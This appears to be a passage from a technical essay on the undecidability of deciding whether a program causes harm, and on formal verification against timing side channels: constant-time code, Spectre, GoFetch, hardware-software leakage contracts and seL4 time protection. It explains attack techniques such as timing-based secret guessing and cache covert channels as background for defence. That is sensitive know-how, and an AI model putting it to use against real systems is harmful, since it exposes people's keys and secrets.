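The last two rows assume unlimited memory, hardware that a program can disturb, and simulations that can suffer. If no program can do the harm in question, H is empty and an algorithm that always outputs "harmless" is correct. H would be empty for mind crime on an ordinary computer if integrated information theory implies that nothing simulated there is conscious.

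### Inaction and very long delays

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Their reduction would fail under this law if somebody needed the robot's help, because the robot would break it either way. The robot hurts people if the simulated machine halts, and otherwise waits forever while the person who needs help comes to harm.

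The mirrored form works instead if a rescue counts however late it comes. We would replace the harmful instruction with one that carries out the rescue. But a drowning person can't wait indefinitely. If the rescue must come within five minutes, a longer delay and an endless wait are both fatal, as with a fixed budget. For a known input, we can then settle the question by simulating the first five minutes of the robot's program running.

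Other harms are possible only before a certain time, which is easy to overlook. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only six working states that halts after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take more than 10³⁶⁵¹⁷ years. If a program had to finish running this machine before reaching its harmful instruction, there would presumably be nobody left to harm by then.

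The reduction therefore assumes that potential victims will always exist. If we instead agreed on a date after which no human could be harmed, it would be decidable in principle whether a program does harm on a given input. This wouldn't help in practice if the date were far in the future, because the check might have to simulate the program until then.

### When the simulated machine does the harm

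The condition fails for hardware disturbance because endless silent runs can differ in whether they do harm. Kim and colleagues' two memory loops both run forever without performing an action, but only one of them flips bits on a susceptible memory module. Mind crime has the same problem, since an endless simulation of a person in pain may be harmful, unlike an empty loop.

Suppose M simulates a suffering person and never halts. W then does harm without reaching *b*, so a verdict of "harmful" doesn't show that M halts, as the proof requires. Alfonseca and colleagues treat a Turing machine as isolated from the outside world to avoid this problem, but isolation doesn't protect a person inside the simulation.

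The proof requires only a collection of waiting parts that are harmless when they run forever, such that no algorithm can determine which of them end. Other endless silent runs may be harmful, and the waiting parts don't have to simulate Turing machines.

### Waiting by solving an equation

Hilbert's tenth problem, which Brossard used to prove Rice's theorem, provides such waiting parts. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can determine in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich completed the work in 1970. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) gives the result in a form that suits this proof: for any Turing machine, one can construct an equation that has a solution exactly if the machine halts.

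Let P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 be such an equation. The new program does the following:

1. Go through all lists of *k* non-negative whole numbers in a fixed order, starting with the smallest.
2. Calculate P for each list.
3. If the result is 0, stop searching and run *b*.

If the equation has a solution, the search eventually finds it, though *How to Solve a Diophantine Equation* (2010) points out that we don't know beforehand how far we have to search. If there is no solution, the search never ends. So if an endless search is harmless and *b* stays harmful after any finite search, the program is harmful exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm for H would then let us decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do. We construct the equation before writing the program, so the program never simulates the machine.

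Brossard also wrote a C program that carries out this search for any polynomial the user enters. For *x*² − *y*² − *z*² − 1 = 0, it stops at the solution (1, 0, 0). For *x*² + 1 = 0, it runs forever, even though a person can see at once that it has no solution. The program uses integers of unlimited size because a fixed-size counter would eventually reach its limit and make the search finite.

Very simple equations aren't enough for undecidability. Bayer, David and colleagues (2025), in *Diophantine Equations over ℤ*, note that algorithms exist for equations with one unknown and for equations of degree two. Sun (2026), in *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers*, proved that ten unknowns are enough if they can be any integers. But equations with few unknowns can have enormous degrees. Bayer and colleagues proved undecidability for equations with eleven unknowns and degrees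 up to about 1.7 × 10⁶³.

The waiting part is simpler if its equation has more unknowns. The mathematician James Jones found a *universal* equation, which can stand in for any of the others if we set a few numbers in it, called parameters. It has degree 4 and 58 unknowns. According to *On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* (2026), evaluating it takes at most 100 arithmetic operations.

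Every waiting part can therefore be the same short loop with different parameters. We then have to assume only that this loop does no harm, not that every simulated Turing machine is harmless.

### Is the search harmless?

On real hardware, the search still uses electricity and memory. As its numbers grow, it has to move more data, and a poorly written implementation might open the same row of memory often enough to flip bits. Pauses between calculations would reduce this risk without changing whether the search ends, but only measurements can show how long the pauses need to be on a particular computer.

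Pauses don't solve the problem of electricity, because an endless search uses an unlimited amount. Brossard's proof suggests a way around this, since it compares the verdicts on two programs that perform the same search. In the adapted version, one program would do something harmless after finding a solution and the other something harmful. The comparison works whether or not an endless search is harmful, but it requires every *finite* search to be harmless, since otherwise the supposedly harmless program would do harm too. It can't be used with a fixed energy budget, because a long enough search would exceed the budget.

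The two endless runs also have to be physically alike. This takes some care, because Brumley and Boneh found that six instructions that do nothing could reverse a timing difference by shifting the code after them. One solution is to give both programs identical code, including both endings, and have each program choose its ending by reading a single stored bit after the search.

For simulated minds, the main objection is that the equation describes the machine. Brossard explains that the construction turns the rules for the machine's steps into equations and combines them into one, using the fact that *p*² + *q*² = 0 only if *p* and *q* are both 0. A solution is in effect a coded record of a complete run. If the machine simulates a suffering person, the search for a solution might have to calculate with a record of that suffering.

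In the one-program version, the search has to be harmless only when the equation has no solution, and in that case it never tests a number that records a complete halting run. But it may still test numbers that correctly describe the machine's first million steps and then contain a mistake. In the two-program version, the search also has to be harmless when it finds a solution, so the objection is stronger.

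I don't think testing such a record is the same as running the simulation. In a simulation, each state produces the next, whereas the search generates each list of numbers by counting and then checks it with the same arithmetic. If mental states depend on their causal relations, as functionalists hold, this difference is a good reason to doubt that the search contains the person. But a functionalist could reply that checking the record recreates some of those relations, and no accepted theory of consciousness settles the matter.

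On a stronger view, a computer creates a mind whenever it stores a number that encodes that mind. A program that only counts upwards would then eventually create every mind that a number can encode, so almost any long count could be harmful, including the searches in both versions of the proof.

The program could also use a different waiting part. Sun (2026), in *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns*, reports that OpenAI proved that no algorithm can determine in general whether polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, so the program could search through fractions instead. Any replacement would still use energy and would need its own argument that it contains no minds.

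### Harms that fail the condition

If a kind of harm fails the condition, this proof doesn't work, but whether a program does that harm may still be undecidable. Gajser's results on time limits provide an example. Suppose a program is harmful if it takes more than *n* + 1 steps on some input of length *n*. As with a fixed budget, an endless run is harmful, and so is any program that starts after a long enough delay. The condition therefore fails in both forms, yet for machines with several tapes it is undecidable whether a program is harmful in this sense.

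Gajser's proof avoids long delays by using the input as a clock, which spreads the simulation over infinitely many inputs. This doesn't work for a fixed limit of 1,000 steps, because only finitely many inputs matter.

Whether a program does harm can also be undecidable when every program halts. Some programming languages guarantee halting, for example by fixing the number of rounds of every loop before it starts. Amer and colleagues note that if a program's text gives a computable limit on its steps, we can determine whether it performs a harmful action on a given input by running it. But whether some input leads to harm is still undecidable when inputs can be any length. For the same reason, Melo and colleagues' halting requirement doesn't make alignment decidable.

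*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) shows exactly which properties of a function an algorithm can confirm from a program in such a language. Having the program helps surprisingly little, because we can confirm the same properties by looking up values of the function, as long as we know an upper limit on the size of the smallest program that computes it.

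## Whether physical side effects can be written into a model that a proof can use

Proving that a program has no harmful physical side effects requires a mathematical model of the hardware. Researchers have made the most progress with secrets leaked through timing. They choose a *leakage model*, a formal statement of what an observer can learn from a run beyond its outputs, and add that information to the program's trace. They then try to prove that the trace doesn't depend on any secret.

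*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a model that was common among cryptographers until 2018. It exposes which branches a program takes, which memory addresses it accesses, and the values it gives to any instruction whose duration depends on them. The model has no clock and relies on the assumption that two runs take the same time if they match in these respects.

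### Comparing pairs of runs

Write L(*x*, *s*) for the trace that the model exposes when a program runs with public input *x* and secret *s*. The program satisfies *noninterference* if

L(*x*, *s*) = L(*x*, *s*′)

for every public input *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′. An observer who knows *x* and sees the trace then learns nothing about the secret from it.

A single run can't show whether a program leaks a secret. A program that reads three bytes and stops leaks nothing if it always reads three, but it leaks if a different secret would have made it read four. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains that information-flow requirements generally relate several runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements *hyperproperties* in 2008. An ordinary trace property, such as "never overwrites the disk", allows or forbids individual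 traces, whereas a hyperproperty allows or forbids whole sets of traces. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule, which compares what a program publishes for two values of a secret, is also a hyperproperty.

Noninterference covers only leaks. A program that wastes a year of electricity before every answer satisfies it if the waste is the same for every secret. A proof that rules out wasted energy or flipped bits needs a different requirement and usually a different model.

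### Two ways to check a secret word

Suppose a server stores a secret word and checks whether a visitor's guess matches it. The simplest program compares the two words one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. A more careful program does the following:

1. Set a number *d* to 0.
2. For each position, calculate a number that is 0 only if the two bytes are equal, and merge it into *d* in such a way that *d* can never return to 0.
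3. Calculate the answer from *d* by arithmetic, without a branch. The answer is "yes" if *d* is 0 and "no" otherwise.

If the visitor guesses LAMP, with one byte per letter, the programs read these positions:

| Secret word | Stops at the first difference | Reads every byte |
|---|---|---|
| PLUM | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| LIME | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| LAMP | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The first program violates noninterference, because its trace for the same guess depends on the secret. An attacker who can time it precisely can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the second byte. For a 16-byte secret, this takes at most 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ without the timing.

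The second program reads the same addresses in the same order for every secret, and it branches only on the length of the words, which is public. It therefore satisfies noninterference under this model. Its answer still reveals whether the guess was right, as intended.

Both programs compute the same function, so noninterference is an intensional property. Noninterference is undecidable in general, but a few lines of reasoning prove it for the second program.

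### Proofs for cryptographic code

Real cryptographic code is much longer, so researchers have built tools to check it. An early one was ct-verif, from 2016. As Reineke describes it, the tool combines two copies of a program into one larger program. The copies receive the same public inputs but may have different secrets, and ct-verif tries to prove that they never differ in anything the leakage model exposes. This turns a question about pairs of runs into a question about single runs of the larger program, which ordinary verification tools can handle.

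HACL\* and EverCrypt are cryptographic libraries with formal proofs that their code follows the constant-time rules. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that HACL\* assumes integer multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors. The proofs are still valid under that assumption, but on those processors a secret could affect how long a multiplication takes.

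### Branches that the compiler adds

A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can undo a programmer's precautions. *Breaking Bad* (2024) reports that compilers commonly add branches to skip slow calculations.

For example, suppose a program always calculates a number and then multiplies it by a secret bit, so that its timing doesn't reveal the bit. A compiler may add a branch that skips the calculation when the bit is 0. The output is the same and the program is often faster, but its running time now depends on the bit.

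*Breaking Bad* found these changes both in the part of the compiler shared by all processor types and in the parts specific to particular processors. ct-verif analyses an intermediate form of the code, before the compiler turns it into machine instructions, so its proof would not cover a branch added after that point. *Breaking Bad* concludes that such leaks are very hard to avoid without analysing the finished binary.

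### Memory accesses that the processor adds

The conclusion of a correct proof about the binary can still fail to hold on a real processor if the processor does things that the model leaves out. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit processors that predict which way a branch will go and start on the next instructions early. Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a list, reads the entry there, and uses that entry as the address for a second read. If the position is past the end, the program skips both reads, but a processor that predicted the wrong branch may already have performed them. The processor discards the results, but the second read still changes the cache in a way that depends on data from outside the list. The model's trace contains neither read, because the model leaves out this early execution.

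*GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a different gap, caused by the *prefetcher* that many processors use to load data into the cache before the program asks for it. Some prefetchers look at the data a program is using, and if a value looks like a memory address, they load whatever is stored there. A program can follow the constant-time rules and never use a secret as an address, yet the prefetcher may still treat the secret as one. An attacker may be able to choose inputs that combine with the secret to form something like an address only when a guess about the secret is right. The state of the cache then reveals whether the guess was right.

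The researchers found such prefetchers in many Apple processors. On their website, *GoFetch*, they say they extracted keys from four cryptographic programs, including OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange and implementations of two newer methods, Kyber and Dilithium. In December 2024 they reported that they had also worked out how a similar prefetcher in Intel processors behaves.

The proofs were about a different program or a different machine from the one in use, so the compiler branches and the prefetcher don't show an error in them.

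### Contracts between hardware and software

The manual for a processor's instruction set specifies what each instruction computes but usually not how long it takes or what it leaves in the cache. A chip designer can therefore add a prefetcher that leaks information without violating the manual. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) proposed filling this gap with contracts that specify what a processor may leak.

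Reineke gives the formal condition. Let C(σ) be the trace that the contract exposes when a run begins in state σ, and let A(σ) be what an attacker observes on the actual processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states σ and σ′ with the same contents in their caches and other hidden parts,

C(σ) = C(σ′) implies A(σ) = A(σ′).

A programmer then only has to prove that C doesn't depend on secrets. If the processor satisfies the contract, A doesn't depend on them either. This lets the programmer work without knowing about the cache and the chip designer without knowing about the program.

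In one of Reineke's examples, a simple processor takes 32 cycles for a division, except when the divisor is 0 or 1, which takes one cycle. A contract that exposes every divisor is sound for this processor. A contract that exposes only the number being divided is unsound, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 gives the same contract trace but different timings. A third contract, which exposes only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, is also sound, and it allows a program to divide by a secret that is always larger than 1.

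A contract that exposed everything would be sound for any processor, but no program that handled secrets could satisfy noninterference under it. The hard part is finding a contract that exposes little enough to be useful but that real processors still satisfy.

Researchers have proved that some simple processors satisfy such contracts. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023) covers three designs. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) applies its method to four processors, three of which can execute instructions out of order, but notes that more complex designs remain a challenge.

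The processors in most computers are far more complex, and their makers keep the designs secret, so outside researchers can only test them. The tool Revizor generates pairs of inputs with the same contract trace, runs them on a real chip and looks for differences that an attacker could observe. Follow-up work with improved test generation found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which the time certain instructions take doesn't depend on their data, but according to Reineke, these guarantees don't rule out variation caused by the processor's guesses. How to express the guarantees precisely as leakage contracts was still an open question in October 2026.

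### One proof from program to circuit

Lau and colleagues connected the two halves in a single machine-checked proof. The program implements Salsa20, an encryption method, and is compiled with a standard compiler. The processor is a small design that predicts branches and handles interrupts.

On the software side, an automatic analysis labels each byte of data as public or secret and follows the labels through the binary. It rejects the program if a secret could affect a branch, an address or how long an instruction takes. With the key and the message labelled secret, the analysis accepted the Salsa20 program in under a second. The proof doesn't depend on the compiler, because the analysis works on the finished binary.

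For the hardware, they imagined a second copy of the processor that receives only public information. Its memory starts with dummy values instead of secrets, and it uses the contract trace to determine which branches to take and which addresses to use. They proved that the real processor always has the same timing as this copy. Since the copy has no access to the secrets, the secrets can't affect the real processor's timing.

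Their first contract was incomplete because, like the usual constant-time rules, it didn't expose writes to the settings that control interrupts. One of those settings determines where the processor jumps when an interrupt arrives, so a secret stored there would affect what the processor does next. They couldn't complete the proof until they added these writes to the contract. An earlier proof about constant-time software had missed the same leak because it didn't cover the hardware.

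The final theorem doesn't mention the contract, so a mistake in the contract can't make the theorem false. It does depend on other things, including a model of memory, a 200-line translator from the verified design to a standard hardware language, and the proof checker. The theorem covers timing in whole clock cycles but not power use. The processor supports only part of a standard instruction set and had not yet been tested as part of a complete chip.

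### The seL4 kernel

Cryptographers can write their own code carefully, but an operating system also has to run code that nobody has checked. The best-studied case is seL4, a *microkernel*, or an operating system's core reduced to a few essential functions. In 2009 seL4 became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Researchers later proved that seL4 enforces confidentiality. The proof compares two runs that differ only in a secret belonging to one program, and shows that a program without permission to learn the secret can't tell the runs apart. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed this proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

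But these proofs cover only information that one program stores and another reads. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 verification didn't model time, so it couldn't rule out leaks through timing.

For example, a malicious program with access to a secret could signal to a spy program even if they share no memory. The spy fills the cache with its own data. The malicious program then runs, and to send a 1 it uses enough memory to push some of the spy's data out. When the spy runs again, it measures how long its data takes to load. Both programs access only memory that they are allowed to use.

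Ge (2018) proposed in *Time Protection* that the operating system should prevent this, and built a version of seL4 that tries to. It divides the large caches between programs, so that one program can't displace another's data. The small caches and predictors inside a processor core can't be divided this way, so the kernel erases them whenever it switches programs. Erasing can take longer when there is more to erase, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

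Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no instructions to erase some of this hidden state, so software alone couldn't close all the leaks. Researchers at ETH Zurich therefore added an instruction, fence.t, to the open-source processor core CVA6. This instruction resets all the hidden state in the core and then waits until a set time.

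### A proof without a detailed model of the cache

In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues set out to prove that this protection works. Manufacturers don't specify the exact order in which a processor accesses memory, so the team couldn't predict it. They worked with the set of all addresses the kernel might touch while serving a program, and proved their result for every possible sequence of accesses within that set.

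They made equally cautious assumptions about the state inside the core. Their model allows a running program to put its secrets anywhere in that state, in any form, because the kernel will erase all of that state before another program runs. The proof therefore does not have to describe how a branch predictor works, and needs only the assumption that the erasure is complete.

The result is that no secret reaches any state another program can observe, provided that the kernel switches programs correctly on hardware that meets the stated requirements and touches only addresses that belong to the current program, apart from a little shared data that it treats separately. The result applies to a single processor core and to programs that aren't allowed to communicate.

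The work also exposed a mistake in an earlier defence. A small amount of kernel data has to stay in a part of the cache that several programs can affect. Ge's version loaded all this data at every switch to leave the cache in the same state each time. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads can't guarantee this unless one knows exactly how the cache decides what to discard. In *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), Sison reports that when the same technique was later tested on memory shared by two programs, information still leaked if the shared area was large enough.

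Buckley and colleagues also measured one leak directly. A malicious program either made a request to the kernel or did nothing, and a spy program made the same request and timed it. When both programs used the same copy of the kernel, each attempt carried about 0.0096 bits of information. At a thousand attempts a second, the leak could in principle transmit a 256-bit key in about 27 seconds. When each program had its own copy, the figure fell to 0.0001 bits, no more than the researchers would expect from sampling error.

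### Progress on seL4 in 2025 and 2026

Work on time protection stopped when its funding ran out. It restarted in January 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur, according to the project's website, Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*.

The main obstacle has been the size of the existing proofs, which contain well over a million lines. The original plan was to make the kernel's specification record every address it touched. But many proofs relied on memory reads changing nothing, and now each read changed the record. Sison counted more than 685 broken proofs, on top of those the team had already repaired.

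The team now fixes the set of allowed addresses in advance and tries to prove that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside that set. In September 2026 they were still working on this proof for the abstract specification and hadn't finished extending it to the C code. So seL4 has a proof of confidentiality for stored data and a conditional proof for timing, but no complete proof that the kernel meets the timing proof's conditions.

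When one program may send data to another but not receive any, shared memory can still leak information back to the sender, because the receiver's reads affect how fast the sender can write. Copying the data between separate areas of memory closes this leak but adds about 19% to 34% overhead to each page transfer. The team is therefore moving to hardware with a cache that the kernel can divide and erase in sections.

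The kernel proof assumes that the fence.t instruction erases everything. A company called PlanV is due to verify the circuit that implements the instruction.

### What could show that a model is complete enough

A single pair of runs refutes a leakage model if the model gives both runs the same trace but an attacker can tell them apart. No number of matching pairs proves that the model covers every leak, since the next pair might differ. The seL4 measurements, for instance, are good evidence that separate kernel copies stop one particular attack, but they don't rule out other attacks.

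A search of the circuit design gives stronger evidence. *AutoCC* (Orenes-Vera, Yun and colleagues, 2023) compares two copies of a circuit that may do different things at first, then switch to running the same program. The tool looks for any difference that this program could detect after the switch. It found known and previously unknown leaks in four open-source designs, including CVA6, without anyone specifying where to look. But such a search often covers only a limited number of clock cycles, so it could miss leaks that appear later.

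A full proof about the circuit, like the one for the Salsa20 processor, has no such limit and covers even timing leaks nobody has thought of, as long as they arise within the circuit it describes. If that circuit contained a prefetcher like the one in Apple's processors, the proof would fail, because the timing would depend on secret data. But Lau and colleagues assume that the time memory takes to respond can depend on the address but not on the data stored there. A data-dependent prefetcher in the memory system would violate that assumption, and their proof wouldn't detect it.

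Physical effects below the level of the circuit description are even harder to model. A proof that counts clock cycles can't exclude the leak that Wang and colleagues found through changes in clock speed. A circuit description in which each memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it also leaves out Rowhammer. Researchers can extend the models, and Reineke cites a proof that a small processor is protected against attacks that measure its power use. But every proof starts from a description of the hardware, so it can't show that the description includes everything the physical chip does.

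I don't think any evidence could show that a model is complete without qualification. A more realistic question is whether it is complete enough for a particular device and observer, such as someone who can time a server's replies over a network. Good evidence would combine a proof that extends to the circuit, measurements showing that the manufactured chip behaves as described, and determined attacks by people whose instruments are at least as precise as the observer's. Even then, someone could discover a new effect.

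Engineers can also reduce the number of effects a model has to include. If they fix the clock speed and erase a predictor, the model doesn't have to describe how data affects the speed or how the predictor works. This seems more promising than trying to list every leak in a processor designed without regard to leaks, because a few simple hardware requirements are easier to test and prove than a complete description of the hardware.
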